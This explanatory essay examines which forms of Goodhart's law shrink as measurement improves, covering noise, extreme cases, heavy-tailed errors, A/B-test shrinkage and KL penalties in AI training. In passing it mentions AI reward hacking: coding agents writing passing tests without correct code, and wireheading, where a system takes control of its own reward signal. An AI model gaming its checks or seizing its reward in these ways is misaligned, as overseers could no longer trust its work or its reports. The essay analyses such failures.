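# Which varieties of Goodhart's law shrink as measurement improves

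## Four ways a measure can fail, and five ways to improve it

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking a goal once people or machines optimize the measure. For example, a school that drills its pupils for one exam can raise its scores while the pupils learn little else. A better measure, such as a better exam, sometimes fixes this kind of failure and sometimes changes nothing, because several mechanisms can break a measure and "better" can refer to several kinds of improvement.

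The economist Charles Goodhart stated the law in 1975, when writing about Britain's control of its money supply. He said that a regularity seen in past statistics "will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it in order to control something. Most people know the law in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording, that a measure which becomes a target "ceases to be a good measure".

The *goal*, G, is what somebody wants, and the *proxy*, M, is what they measure and optimize instead. The *discrepancy*, M − G, is the difference between the two, whether it comes from chance or systematic bias. Subtracting them only makes sense if they share a scale, so a basketball scout who uses height as a proxy for skill first has to convert each height into the typical skill of players that tall. *Optimization pressure* is how hard somebody optimizes the proxy, for example how many candidates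 a recruiter searches or how far a developer trains a model.

The word "discrepancy" comes from El-Mhamdi and Hoang's *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024). They call Goodhart's law "strong" when, among the highest-scoring options, a higher score goes with less of the goal. In milder cases, a high score only overstates how much of the goal is achieved.

Many current examples come from AI training, which has its own vocabulary. The *policy* is the AI model that developers train or select to score well. The proxy may be a *reward model*, a second model trained to predict which outputs people prefer, or a *verifier*, a program or model that checks whether an output meets stated criteria. Researchers can rarely observe the goal itself, so in experiments they substitute a *reference judge*, a stronger or fixed evaluator that nobody optimizes against.

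### Four mechanisms

In *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017), Scott Garrabrant proposed that the law covers at least four mechanisms and illustrated each with an example from basketball. Manheim and Garrabrant's more formal *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) kept the four names and divided most of the categories further.

*Regressional Goodhart* is the effect of noise. If the proxy equals the goal plus random error, an option with a very high score probably has both a high value of the goal and a lucky error. Height helps in basketball, but the best player when Garrabrant wrote was 6 feet 3 inches tall, and a random seven-footer in their twenties would probably not play as well. The winner's curse at auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the prize, has the same cause. Garrabrant regards regressional Goodhart as by far the most benign of the four. Someone who knows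 only the players' heights should still pick the tallest, but expect less of them.

Manheim and Garrabrant write that the regressional effect "cannot be avoided", because any inexact measure diverges from the goal among the top scorers. The effect is small, though, when little of the spread in scores comes from error. A person who knows how noisy the scores are can also discount them. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency* that this discounted figure, a Bayes estimate, removes the predictable disappointment but need not lead to a better choice, because it draws on the same score. It does lead to a better choice in some cases. Suppose the goal follows a bell curve around zero with a variance of 1, and the instrument errs by exactly 10, up or down with equal odds. A reading of 9 then almost certainly means −1, and a reading of −9 almost certainly means 1, so someone who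 knows the pattern of the errors can correct nearly all of them and pick the better option without changing the instrument.

*Extremal Goodhart* occurs in unusual cases, where the usual relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. Height is linked to basketball skill among people with ordinary bodies, but ranking every prospect in history by height alone would put Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record, first. He reached 8 feet 11 inches because of a pituitary disorder, needed leg braces and had little feeling in his legs and feet.

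Manheim and Garrabrant split the extremal category in two. In *model insufficiency*, the relation between proxy and goal may be the same everywhere, but the model of it is too crude. For example, a straight line can fit a gentle curve well over the ordinary range of data and miss badly further out. In a *change in regime*, the relation itself is different outside the ordinary range. Wind speed depends on height differently near the ground than above the atmospheric boundary layer, so a rule that is correct at low altitude fails higher up. A wind gauge may also read too low in winds beyond its design range.

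More data and a richer model can fix model insufficiency, and Manheim and Garrabrant see no fundamental obstacle to an accurate enough estimate. But greater precision within the old range won't fix a change in regime. That requires measurements beyond the boundary or, in the gauge example, a sturdier gauge.

*Causal Goodhart* arises when someone raises the proxy but the goal does not follow, because the two are correlated without the proxy causing the goal. In Garrabrant's example, the goal is height and the proxy is basketball skill. A person who wants to be taller notices that tall people tend to be good at basketball and starts practising, which improves their skill but not their height.

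According to Manheim and Garrabrant, an intervention can break the link between a measure and its goal in three ways. It may act on a *shared cause*. A teacher who drills general test-taking skill can raise the marks on two tests, and afterwards a mark on one is a poorer guide to the other. It may act on an *intermediary* that carries the goal's influence to the measure, as when cooling a feverish patient lowers the thermometer reading but leaves the infection alone. Or it may be *metric manipulation*, such as a teacher altering grades. All three can happen even when the original model is correct. For example, a planner may have a correct account of the wind at a site, then make it wrong by building so many windmills that they slow the wind.

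In 2017 Garrabrant could not think of a good AI example of the causal kind, but AI agents that write software have since provided one. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) describes unit tests, the small checks that programmers write for their own code, as "a symptom of good code, not a cause of it". Careful development tends to produce both tests and correct programs, but a language model can produce passing tests without that care.

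*Adversarial Goodhart* needs a second party. Aspiring professionals know that scouts like height, so they may lie about theirs. Manheim and Garrabrant sort such cases by where the other party's motive comes from. In *adversarial misalignment*, an agent with its own aims acts in advance, knowing which measure the regulator will select on. In their model, the agent ties its aim to the error term in the regulator's measure. This produces no correlation that an auditor could find across all cases, but once the regulator keeps only the high scorers, the errors among them run high and the agent achieves its aim. In a *cobra effect*, the regulator creates the motive by attaching a reward to the measure. The name comes from a story, possibly untrue, that British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras and some people bred cobras to collect it.

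### Telling them apart

Garrabrant tests for a causal failure by looking for cases that already have a high proxy value instead of producing them. If the problem goes away, it was causal. For example, you can find tall people by picking out skilled basketball players, but training people in basketball will not make them taller.

A thought experiment can separate extremal from regressional failures. In a *bivariate normal* population, the proxy and the goal each follow a bell curve, and plotting one against the other gives an elliptical cloud of points around a straight line. The same line holds even at extreme values, so extremal failure disappears. The regressional gap remains because top scores are still partly due to error.

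Garrabrant then adds a large circular boundary, outside which no options exist. A modest search for high proxy values still finds options that score well on both the proxy and the goal. An enormous search ends at the point on the circle where the proxy is highest, and there the goal is near its average. Hardly any naturally occurring cases lie near the circle, so we can't predict this result from the ordinary correlation.

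A more practical sign is whether the goal keeps rising with the proxy, as it must if independent, well-behaved noise is the only problem. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found that their stand-in for the goal began to fall under strong optimization against a reward model, so either the noise was of a worse kind or another mechanism was at work.

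No comparable statistical test identifies adversarial cases, which are distinguished by an agent who knows about the measure and wants something else. They are also hard to detect early. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that, roughly speaking, the varieties appear in order as optimization grows stronger: regressional, causal, extremal, then adversarial. Good behaviour under light optimization is therefore weak evidence of good behaviour under heavy optimization.

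### Disputes over the categories

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a forum post, objects that regressional Goodhart "isn't Goodhart". Height was an imperfect guide to basketball skill before anyone selected on it, and it is no worse a guide among seven-footers, so no regularity has collapsed. The critic would reserve the name for failures beyond the error that any imperfect correlation brings. The post also calls "adversarial" too broad to be very useful, and argues that because this category is defined in terms of agents and the others in terms of statistics, it is hard to show that the four do not overlap.

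Manheim and Garrabrant had already conceded part of this in a footnote, which says that their categories do not match what Goodhart originally discussed. Garrabrant thinks the adversarial kind is the main mechanism behind the original law. On the overlap, Manheim replied under the post that failures among many agents are the same failures a single optimizer can suffer, caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. For instance, a player who lies about height makes the measurement worse, so scouts who select on it select more error. The names therefore pick out mechanisms, and Manheim and Garrabrant say that several often act in the same case.

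Mateusz's rival scheme, in *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, sorts failures by what the optimizer got wrong: which variables cause which, the form of the dependence, or the spread of the random components. Causal failures become errors about structure, and extremal failures become errors about form. An adversary is just one reason why the world at the time of acting differs from the world at the time of learning. Mateusz traces regressional failures to a path by which an action affects the measure without passing through the goal, rather than to randomness, as one might expect. On that reading, a more precise instrument helps little because it would record the side effect just as accurately. Precision helps far more in Manheim and Garrabrant's model, where the discrepancy is random noise.

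The term "regressional" has also come to be used more loosely. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* applies it to any correlation that degrades under optimization pressure. Its example is a coding agent that is told to make a program fast and writes one that is fast but unmaintainable. This failure comes from leaving maintainability out of the proxy, not from noise, so measuring speed more precisely would not fix it.

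### What "more accurate" can mean

In *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, Manheim (2018) divides the work of improving a measure into bringing it closer to the goal and keeping people from gaming whatever gap remains. Bringing it closer to the goal can mean improving any of at least four properties, and a designer can improve one without changing the others.

*Precision* is how small the random error is. Measuring a player's height five times and averaging the results improves precision, but height is still only part of skill.

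*Tail accuracy* is how well the proxy ranks the rare cases with the highest scores. An optimizer picks from those cases, so a proxy that is accurate on average can still be inaccurate on the cases that get selected. In best-of-N selection, a common way to get better answers from an AI model, the model produces N answers to the same question and the user gets the one a reward model scores highest. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) calculates that at N = 64, about half of the selection weight falls above the 99th percentile of scores. A flaw confined to the top 1% of scores can therefore affect about half the selections while barely changing the proxy's average accuracy.

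In one of their simulations, where the worst candidates had the noisiest scores, the proxy reached a rank accuracy of 0.828, but the goal still fell as the search widened. In real pools of AI answers, Gui and colleagues found that such failures were rare and occurred only in code generation. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) finds that over-optimization in training also comes mainly from the outputs with the highest rewards.

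*Coverage* is the share of what matters to the goal that the proxy includes. Manheim notes that if reading and arithmetic each make up half of a school's rating, science, art and physical education count for zero. Even a crude measure of a neglected subject can be worth adding. A basketball scout could replace height with a weighted sum of height, athleticism, mastery of skills and experience. Broad measures also tend to be harder to game, because their components usually require different behaviour.

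Manheim considers the composite basketball score only a partial solution without a clear *causal* model of what makes a good player. A measure improves causally when it is a cause of the goal, so that raising it raises the goal. Students who sit near the front of a class typically get better grades, but this relation will probably disappear if a teacher moves the weakest students forward. Recording the seats to the nearest centimetre would not help, but measuring attention instead might, if attention produces the better grades.

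*Resistance to tampering* matters when people or machines have a motive to change the score. Having staff measure players' heights barefoot leaves less room for lying than having players fill in a form themselves. Manheim's suggestions include keeping the measure secret, randomizing the weights of its components and choosing the measure only after everyone has acted. But secrecy strains trust, choosing the measure afterwards can invite corruption, and randomization deliberately gives up some precision. In the most direct kind of tampering, which AI researchers call *wireheading*, a system takes control of the signal that rewards it. Demski and Garrabrant leave open whether this is an extremal failure, a causal one or a fifth kind.

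### A simple sorting to test

Garrabrant's remedies may show which improvements address which failures. Garrabrant recommends a proxy that correlates more tightly with the goal only for regressional failures. For causal failures, Garrabrant advises checking that the proxy causes the goal before intervening on the proxy. For adversarial failures, Garrabrant suggests secrecy but doubts that it would work against a superintelligent adversary.

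The main advice for extremal failures is to optimize less hard and to choose an option with a high score but not the highest. One such method, *quantilization*, picks at random from the top fraction f of a set of options that one trusts on the whole. According to Demski and Garrabrant, if the average error across the set is at most c, the expected overestimate among the chosen options is at most c/f. If f is one percent, the expected overestimate could still be as high as 100c.

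In a simple sorting, noise fades as precision improves, while the extremal, causal and adversarial failures persist. Michael McIntyre (2000), of the University of Cambridge, took an earlier, opposing view. He called Goodhart's law a sociological analogue of Heisenberg's uncertainty principle in physics, with more precise measurement causing more disturbance and making the outcome less predictable. The analogy has no mechanism behind it, and none of the four varieties makes precision harmful in itself. Precision could still do harm indirectly, if people rely more heavily on a measure because they trust it more.

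The sorting looks doubtful in places. Model insufficiency is classed as extremal, yet better measurement ought to cure it. Noise can also be worse than the sorting assumes. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that when the error is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that very large errors are rare but much more common than in a bell curve, the highest scores can go with less of the goal. Their model assumes the error is independent of the goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops that assumption and finds cases where the goal collapses faster when the error has a lighter tail.

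*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that a proxy needs to be validated under the selection pressures and interventions it will guide. A good correlation under ordinary conditions is not enough. Drug researchers, central bankers, car regulators and AI developers have all tested proxies under such pressures and interventions, some deliberately and others unintentionally.

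## Choosing the best of many noisy scores

Suppose a recruiter tests 1,000 applicants and hires the one with the highest score. Nobody cheats or crams, and scores relate to ability in the same way for the strongest applicants as for the rest. This rules out the adversarial, causal and extremal failures and leaves only the regressional one. If better measurement reduces any of the four, it should reduce this one, and the case is simple enough to calculate by how much.

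### How much to discount a high score

Here the goal G is an applicant's true ability, and the proxy M is the test score. Assume that ability and noise are independent and that each follows a bell curve centred on zero. The average ability of applicants who score m is then

E[G | M = m] = m · Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(noise))

Var stands for variance, the square of the standard deviation. If noise and ability have equal variance, the fraction is one half, and applicants who score 4 have an average ability of 2.

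To prove this, let k be the fraction and consider G − kM, the part of ability left over after subtracting k times the score. Its covariance with the score is Var(G) − k · Var(M), which is zero because Var(M) = Var(G) + Var(noise). Under these assumptions zero covariance implies independence, so the leftover part averages zero at every score. The average ability of candidates who score m is therefore km.

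Suppose applicants' ability has a standard deviation of 1. The best of 1,000 applicants then has an ability of about 3.24 on average, and a perfect test would find that person. A noisy test creates two problems for the recruiter. The winner's score is higher than their true ability, a gap called *overstatement* here. The winner may also be less able than the best applicant, a shortfall decision theorists call *regret*.

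| Noise (standard deviation) | Applicants | Winner's score | Winner's true value | Best applicant's true value | Overstatement | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 | 2.29 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 3.62 | 2.90 | 3.24 | 0.72 | 0.34 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 3.26 | 3.23 | 3.24 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 1,000,000 | 5.44 | 4.35 | 4.86 | 1.09 | 0.51 |

(All figures are averages over many such searches, and rounding explains differences of 0.01.)

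Halving the noise from 1 to 0.5 removes more than two thirds of the overstatement and almost two thirds of the regret. At 0.1, both are close to zero.

The last row shows stronger optimization, with a million applicants instead of a thousand. The overstatement grows from 0.72 to 1.09, and regret grows too, but the winner's true value rises from 2.90 to 4.35. In this model, the winner's true value is the same share of the best applicant's however many people apply. That share equals the correlation between score and ability, which is 0.89 when the noise is 0.5. A recruiter with a noisy test is therefore never worse off for searching harder, apart from the cost of the search.

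A recruiter who can give only 1,000 tests must trade the size of the pool against the precision of the scores. If each test has noise of 1, testing 1,000 people once produces a hire worth 2.29. Testing 250 people four times each and averaging the results halves the noise and raises the hire's worth to about 2.52. Testing 40 people 25 times each lowers it to 2.12, because the scores are nearly perfect but the best person in such a small pool is usually less talented.

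### Why correcting the score rarely improves the choice

In the second row of the table, a recruiter who knows k can multiply the winning score of 3.62 by 0.8 and correctly expect 2.90. But when every score is equally noisy, this correction doesn't change who gets the job, so the regret of 0.34 remains until somebody measures the applicants better.

Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) show in *Valuing Winners* that overstatement equals regret plus the amount by which the winning score exceeds the true value of the best option. In the example, 0.72 is 0.34 plus 0.38. They also simulated experiments that compare two treatments on 20 to 100 people, and tested several ways of correcting the winner's result. Some gave better forecasts, especially when the treatments were similar. For picking the better treatment, though, they recommend the uncorrected averages, which use all the data to find the winner.

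Correcting an estimate for bias can do harm, because it usually makes the estimate more variable. A manager may then no longer be able to tell whether a new version beats the current one.

### The optimizer's curse

*The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this problem for decision analysts, who estimate the value of several options and recommend the one with the highest estimate. Their clients should expect the recommended option to be worth less, on average, than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased.

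Smith and Winkler give an example with three options, all truly worth zero, whose estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so a client who chooses that option expects 0.85 on average and gets zero. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a forum post, quotes a textbook figure of around 2 for the disappointment with 30 such options. The increase is entirely due to error, since the added options are also worth zero.

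The curse weakens as the gaps between the options' true values grow relative to the noise, whether because the values are further apart or because the measurements are more precise. A simulation error led the original paper to overstate how quickly this happens, and Smith and Winkler (2007) published corrected figures. When the true values are one standard deviation of the noise apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not the 0.22 first published, and the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time. At three standard deviations, the disappointment is 0.07 and the analyst picks the best option 98% of the time.

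Unbiased estimates can reliably disappoint because "unbiased" means only that an analyst's errors would average out if the analyst estimated the same option many times. The client knows the estimate and wants the average true value of options with estimates like that one. In a passage that a commenter quotes under *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, Smith and Winkler call this a matter of "proper conditioning", because the client knows the estimates but not the true values when making the decision.

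Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy. The analyst writes down a *prior*, a distribution for how good such options tend to be, and combines it with each estimate, giving noisier estimates less weight. With bell curves, this amounts to *shrinkage*, which moves each estimate toward the group average so that it keeps only a fraction k of its original distance, with k as in the regression formula. In a common version called *empirical Bayes*, the analyst works out the prior from the estimates.

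Shrinkage can change the choice when some estimates are noisier than others. A commenter on the forum post gives an example with ten boxes of gold coins. The first box has an exact label of 50. On each of the other nine, somebody has added the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die to the true number of coins. The highest of these nine labels is 60, but all nine boxes hold 45 coins. Someone who trusts the labels would take the box marked 60 and get five fewer coins than the first box holds. The nine labels average 48.6 and vary only slightly more than they would from the dice alone, so k is about 0.07. Shrinkage lowers the estimate for the box marked 60 to about 49 coins, so someone who uses it would take the box marked 50.

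Demski and Garrabrant remark in *Embedded Agency* that regressional Goodhart seems the easiest kind to beat: "just use Bayes!" But they give two reasons why this is harder than it sounds. The calculation is often intractable in the cases people care about, and its answer can be trusted only under *realizability*, the assumption that the prior allows for the true state of the world. An analyst with a bad prior will confidently correct the scores in the wrong way. Some commenters on the forum post similarly complain that the remedy moves the difficulty into the choice of prior.

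### What happened in online experiments

Technology companies are a good test case because they select on noisy scores thousands of times a year. In an *A/B test*, a company shows a new feature to a random group of users and compares them with users who don't have it. If the measured gain is high enough, the company launches the feature. Managers often add up the measured gains of the launched features, and the optimizer's curse makes that sum too high on average.

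Kessler (2024), in *Overcoming the Winner's Curse*, estimated how much this kind of selection inflates measured gains at Amazon. Kessler added up the gains in a measure of user engagement from 2023 A/B tests that met a standard launch criterion. After shrinkage, the total was 41% of the raw sum, with a 95% interval from 39% to 43%. The correction also changed the ranking of the company's product groups, since some had noisier tests than others. One group's contribution fell from 3.0% of the raw total to 0.6%, while another group moved from just behind three others to ahead of all three.

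However, Kessler's figure depends on the prior, and the company had no independent measurement of what the launched features achieved. A stricter check is to choose an option with one set of data and estimate its value with another. Garrabrant recommends this in *Goodhart Taxonomy* when a second proxy with independent errors is available.

In *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*, Chou, Gray and colleagues (2025) used 123 past A/B tests at Netflix to compare three rules for deciding what to launch. They divided each test's users into several parts, picked a winner using all the parts but one, and measured that winner on the part left out. They repeated this for every part and averaged the results. The usual method, which measures winners on the same users who made them win, overestimated the gains from these rules. It also rated one of the two new rules far above the other,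 although the two did about equally well on the held-out users. The favoured rule would have raised gains by an estimated 33% over the existing one, and Netflix adopted it on moderate evidence, with p-values between 0.07 and 0.09.

Chou and colleagues also show that a company can't remove the bias by running more tests of the same size, which only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong number. The bias shrinks as each test includes more users. It can be worse when a company uses a quick proxy, such as clicks, to decide what to launch in the hope of keeping subscribers longer. People who click a lot tend to stay subscribed anyway. If chance puts more of them in the group with the new feature, clicks and retention both rise, and clickbait appears to improve retention. This false association is inversely proportional to the number of users in the test.

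*Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) reports an even more direct check at Meta, which had run 167 experiments a second time on new samples. The paper compares three ways of predicting the second result from the first. The raw estimates missed by 1.280 thousandths on average. Ordinary shrinkage reduced the error by 12%, to 1.121, and a more flexible kind by 21%, to 1.012. These percentages probably understate the improvement, because the repeat experiments were also noisy and no correction could predict that noise.

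Ordinary shrinkage did less well because it reduced the largest estimates too much. It assumes that the features' true effects follow a bell curve, but a few of Meta's features were much better than the rest. In simulations where the true effects had very heavy tails, ordinary shrinkage did worse than no correction. The flexible method assumes a wider spread of true effects for an experiment with a more extreme result, so the largest results keep almost all of their measured value. That is sensible when the true effects have heavy tails, but it would be a mistake if the errors had them.

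Kessler's simulations are more reassuring about imperfect priors. Shrinkage reduced the bias in every case except where the company had underestimated the variance of the true effects by a factor of more than four. Mudd and colleagues add that if a team tests the same change repeatedly and reports only the tests the change passed, the ordinary Bayesian correction is not enough, whatever the prior, and the analyst must also model the selection.

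Larger samples attack the problem at its source. Kessler proves that overstatement falls to zero as a test's *power*, its chance of detecting a real effect, approaches 100%. For a feature that passes the launch threshold, the average overstatement is

τ · φ(z) / (1 − Φ(z))

where τ is the standard error, z is the number of standard errors by which the threshold exceeds the true effect, φ is the height of the bell curve at z and Φ is the share of the curve below z. Take a feature whose true effect lies exactly at the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors. It passes half the time, and when it does, the test overstates its effect by 41% on average. With four times as many users the standard error halves. The feature now passes about 97.5% of the time, and the overstatement is only about 1.5%. So the larger sample nearly eliminates the false hope and also rescues a good feature that the company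 would otherwise have rejected half the time. Shrinkage alone could do only the first.

But even the largest companies have a limited number of users to divide among their tests. Mudd and colleagues note that running fewer, larger tests would reduce the overstatement but also the number of ideas a company can try, which is the same problem the recruiter faced. Shrinkage is useful here because it requires almost no extra resources, although it can't recover the good features that a noisy test missed.

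### When the error depends on the goal

So far the noise has been independent of the goal. A test may instead flatter strong applicants or be unduly harsh on them, and *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* works out this case for bell curves. Let a be the variance of the goal, b the variance of the error and c the covariance between the two. When m is large, options that score above m are worth about

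m · (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

on average. If c is zero, the fraction is the same as before.

If the noise is again 0.5 but the error has a correlation of 0.5 with ability, the fraction falls from 0.80 to 0.71. Among 1,000 applicants, the winner scores 4.29 but has an ability of 3.06, so the score overstates ability by 1.23, up from 0.72. The hire is still better than with uncorrelated error, because error that tends to raise strong applicants' scores also separates them more clearly from the weak ones.

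With a correlation of −0.5, the fraction is exactly 1. The winner scores 2.81 and is worth 2.81, but the company has hired a weaker person than it would have with independent noise. A measure can therefore predict its winners' worth more accurately while selecting worse winners, so an auditor who checks only the accuracy of those predictions would prefer the wrong test.

The correlation between score and goal also weakens among the highest scorers, whatever the value of c. With independent noise of 0.5, it is 0.89 among all applicants, about 0.45 among those who score above 3.62 and about 0.35 among those above 5.44. These groups span a narrow range of scores, so most of the remaining differences in ability are unrelated to the score. The average ability still rises, from 3.1 in the group above 3.62 to 4.5 in the group above 5.44. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this combination "benign" Goodhart.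 A weak correlation among the top candidates therefore doesn't prove that further search is useless.

As long as the goal varies more than the error does, a + c is positive and harder selection brings more of the goal. If the error varies more, harder selection can bring less of it, even though everything follows a bell curve. Suppose the error has a standard deviation of 2 and a correlation of −0.75 with ability. The fraction is then −0.25, and the highest scorers are worse than average. If a better test halves the error to 1 without changing the correlation, the fraction becomes 0.5, and the highest scorers are better than average.

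## When errors are rare but very large

A recruiter whose test has bell-curve noise always does better by searching harder, because very large errors practically never happen. When errors are rare but very large, searching harder can make the recruiter do worse, even if the errors are unrelated to the goal, nobody cheats and the test is right almost every time.

Imagine an instrument that reads the goal exactly, except that with probability p it adds 100. The goal follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between reading and goal is then

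1 / √(1 + 10,000 · p · (1 − p))

With one fault in 10,000 readings, the correlation is 0.71. If the maker reduces faults to one in a million, it rises to 0.995.

Suppose someone measures many items and picks the one with the highest reading. Correct readings are all far below 100, so one faulty reading is enough to determine which item is picked. Among 10 million items, even the better instrument produces about ten faulty readings, and the probability that the item picked has a faulty reading is 99.995%. The table gives the average true value of the item picked.

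| Items searched | No faults | One fault in a million | One fault in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.24 | 2.94 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 3.81 | 1.59 |
| 100,000 | 4.38 | 3.97 | 1.50 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 1.96 | 2.51 |
| 10,000,000 | 5.30 | 1.50 | 3.24 |

Making faults a hundred times rarer only allowed a search a hundred times larger before the collapse. In the largest search, the better instrument leads to a worse pick. Every fault adds exactly 100 to the reading, so the highest reading belongs to the best of the faulty items. The worse instrument misreads about 1,000 items and the better one only ten, and the best of 1,000 is likely to be better than the best of ten. If the ten faults varied widely in size, the item with the largest fault would have the highest reading, and its true value would be about average.

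Gui and colleagues prove a general version. If two proxies differ only in how they treat the top share δ of scores, the average results of picking the best of N can differ by at most N · δ times the range of the goal. A flaw confined to the top millionth of scores therefore has little effect on the average result until N approaches a million. Somebody who checked the better instrument on 10,000 items would also miss the flaw 99% of the time. Gui and colleagues warn against extrapolating a rising curve beyond the size of the test pool.

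### Light and heavy tails

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) model the proxy as the goal plus an independent error. They keep only the options that score at least t on the proxy and work out what happens as t grows without bound. An error is heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds x shrinks more slowly than any exponential. A power law, where the chance might fall as 1/x³, is heavy-tailed, while a bell curve is *light-tailed*.

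If the error's tail is heavy enough, then as t grows,

E[G | G + X ≥ t] → E[G]

On average, the selected options end up no better than options picked at random, which Kwa and colleagues call "catastrophic Goodhart". The proof needs two conditions. First, when the sum of two such errors is very large, one of them must nearly always account for it alone. Second, the goal must have a sufficiently lighter tail than the error, so that tᵖ · P(G > t) / P(X > t) goes to zero for some p greater than 1. If instead the error's tail is lighter than every exponential and the goal has no upper limit, the average goal value of the selected options rises without limit.

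The difference comes from the most likely way to reach a high score. Suppose an option's score is the sum of its goal value and an error, and both follow the same standard bell curve. If the score is 10, a goal value of 5 with an error of 5 is about 70 billion times as likely as a goal value of 0 with an error of 10, so a high score is good evidence of a good option. Suppose instead that both have a heavy tail, with a density proportional to exp(−√|x|). Then a goal value of 0 with an error of 10 is nearly four times as likely as an even split, and at a score of 100 the same uneven split is 63 times as likely. A high score therefore usually comes almost entirely from one of the two, and if the error has the heavier tail, it is usually the error.

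A more precise instrument doesn't change this limit. Suppose the chance of an error above x falls as 1/x³, and an engineer makes every error ten times smaller. Errors above any given large size become a thousand times rarer, but their chance still falls as 1/x³, far more slowly than the chance of extreme goal values if the goal follows a bell curve. The engineer can search roughly a thousand times more options before the selected ones again drift back to average.

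Gui and colleagues add a middle case for goals that have a maximum. With bell-curve error, harder selection pushes the goal toward its maximum. With a tail that shrinks exactly exponentially, the goal levels off below the maximum, and with a heavy tail it returns to the average. In simulated searches of up to 512 candidates, the heaviest-tailed errors made the goal fall at all six correlations tested. A higher correlation delayed and softened the fall but did not prevent it. With a heavy but much milder tail, the goal was still rising at 512, although in theory it must eventually fall.

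Besides the strong form of Goodhart's law, El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe a weak form, in which further optimization is useless but harmless. In their example, the goal is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential. Past a certain score, the average goal value among the selected options stops changing, and higher scores give no more information about the goal.

The strong form appears when the error follows a power law. Suppose the error's density falls as 1/x⁴ and the cutoff is a score of 10. An option worth 0 needs an error of at least 10 to pass, and errors that large average 15. An option worth 1 needs an error of at least 9, and errors that large average 13.5, for a score of 14.5. So among the options that pass, those worth 0 have a higher average score than those worth 1.

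El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rule of thumb for such errors, which is that the share of options selected should be no smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation between proxy and goal. At a correlation of 0.9 that means keeping about half of the options, and at 0.99 about 14%. Selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. But with bell curves and a correlation of 0.99, their formula allows selection down to about one option in 50 billion before the proxy loses most of its value as a guide. A designer therefore can't judge how far to trust a proxy from the correlation alone.

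El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that if the goal's tail is even heavier than the error's, the correlation between proxy and goal approaches 1 among the top scorers, so harder selection makes the proxy a better guide.

### Why a KL penalty may not help

AI developers usually try to limit such failures by keeping the trained policy close to the model it started from. They measure the distance with the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. If the new policy produces output x with probability P(x) and the old one with probability Q(x), it is

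KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log(P(x) / Q(x))

The KL divergence between the new policy and the old one is zero if they behave identically, and grows as the new policy favours outputs that the old one rarely produced. Training maximizes the average proxy score minus β times this divergence, so a larger β keeps the new policy closer to the old one.

Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy scores are heavy-tailed, a policy can reach any average score at a KL divergence as close to zero as you like, by occasionally producing outputs with enormous scores. Suppose the chance of a score above x is 1/x³ under the old policy. A new policy that gives outputs scoring above 1,000 once in every 100 responses gains at least 10 points on average, at a KL divergence of about 0.15. One that gives outputs scoring above a million once in every 100,000 responses also gains at least 10 points, at a KL divergence of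 about 0.0003. If the scores followed a bell curve instead, the KL divergence of the first policy would be about 5,000.

If the goal itself is light-tailed, a policy that barely differs from the old one can barely improve the goal, so the huge score comes almost entirely from error. But Kwa and colleagues note that such policies are only one way to score well, and training may not produce them. They consider the failure more likely when developers hold the KL divergence at a fixed value, as some do. They also prove that loosening the penalty raises the goal without limit if the error is instead light-tailed and independent of the goal, and the goal is unbounded.

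Capping the scores would prevent the catastrophe, but a cap can itself be a flaw. If a trading program is rewarded based on capped profits, its reward doesn't reflect how far gains or losses go beyond the cap.

Another option is a penalty that is more sensitive to rare outputs. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces KL with the *Rényi divergence*. One version is the logarithm of the average of P(x)/Q(x) under the new policy. In the example above, that penalty rises from 11.5 to 18.4 between the two policies, while the KL penalty falls nearly to zero. Zhang and colleagues prove that limiting the Rényi divergence keeps the proxy score finite for a family of heavy tails that doesn't include power laws. In their experiments, the Rényi divergence also kept the proxy closer to a reference judge than KL did.

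### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 strings of random text with each model and 16,000 chatbot-written texts with Starling. The scores mostly looked like a bell curve, though Starling's scores for random text were ambiguous. A search for strings with unusually high scores also found none that a policy could exploit without a large KL divergence. Using the best string in 1% of responses would raise the average score by less than 0.03, with a KL divergence of about 13. The search covered only a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings, so it can't rule out heavy tails.

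These results are hard to reconcile with Gao, Schulman and Hilton's finding that optimizing against reward models eventually lowers performance on the goal. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on the goal, which would violate the independence assumption behind their reassuring theorems.

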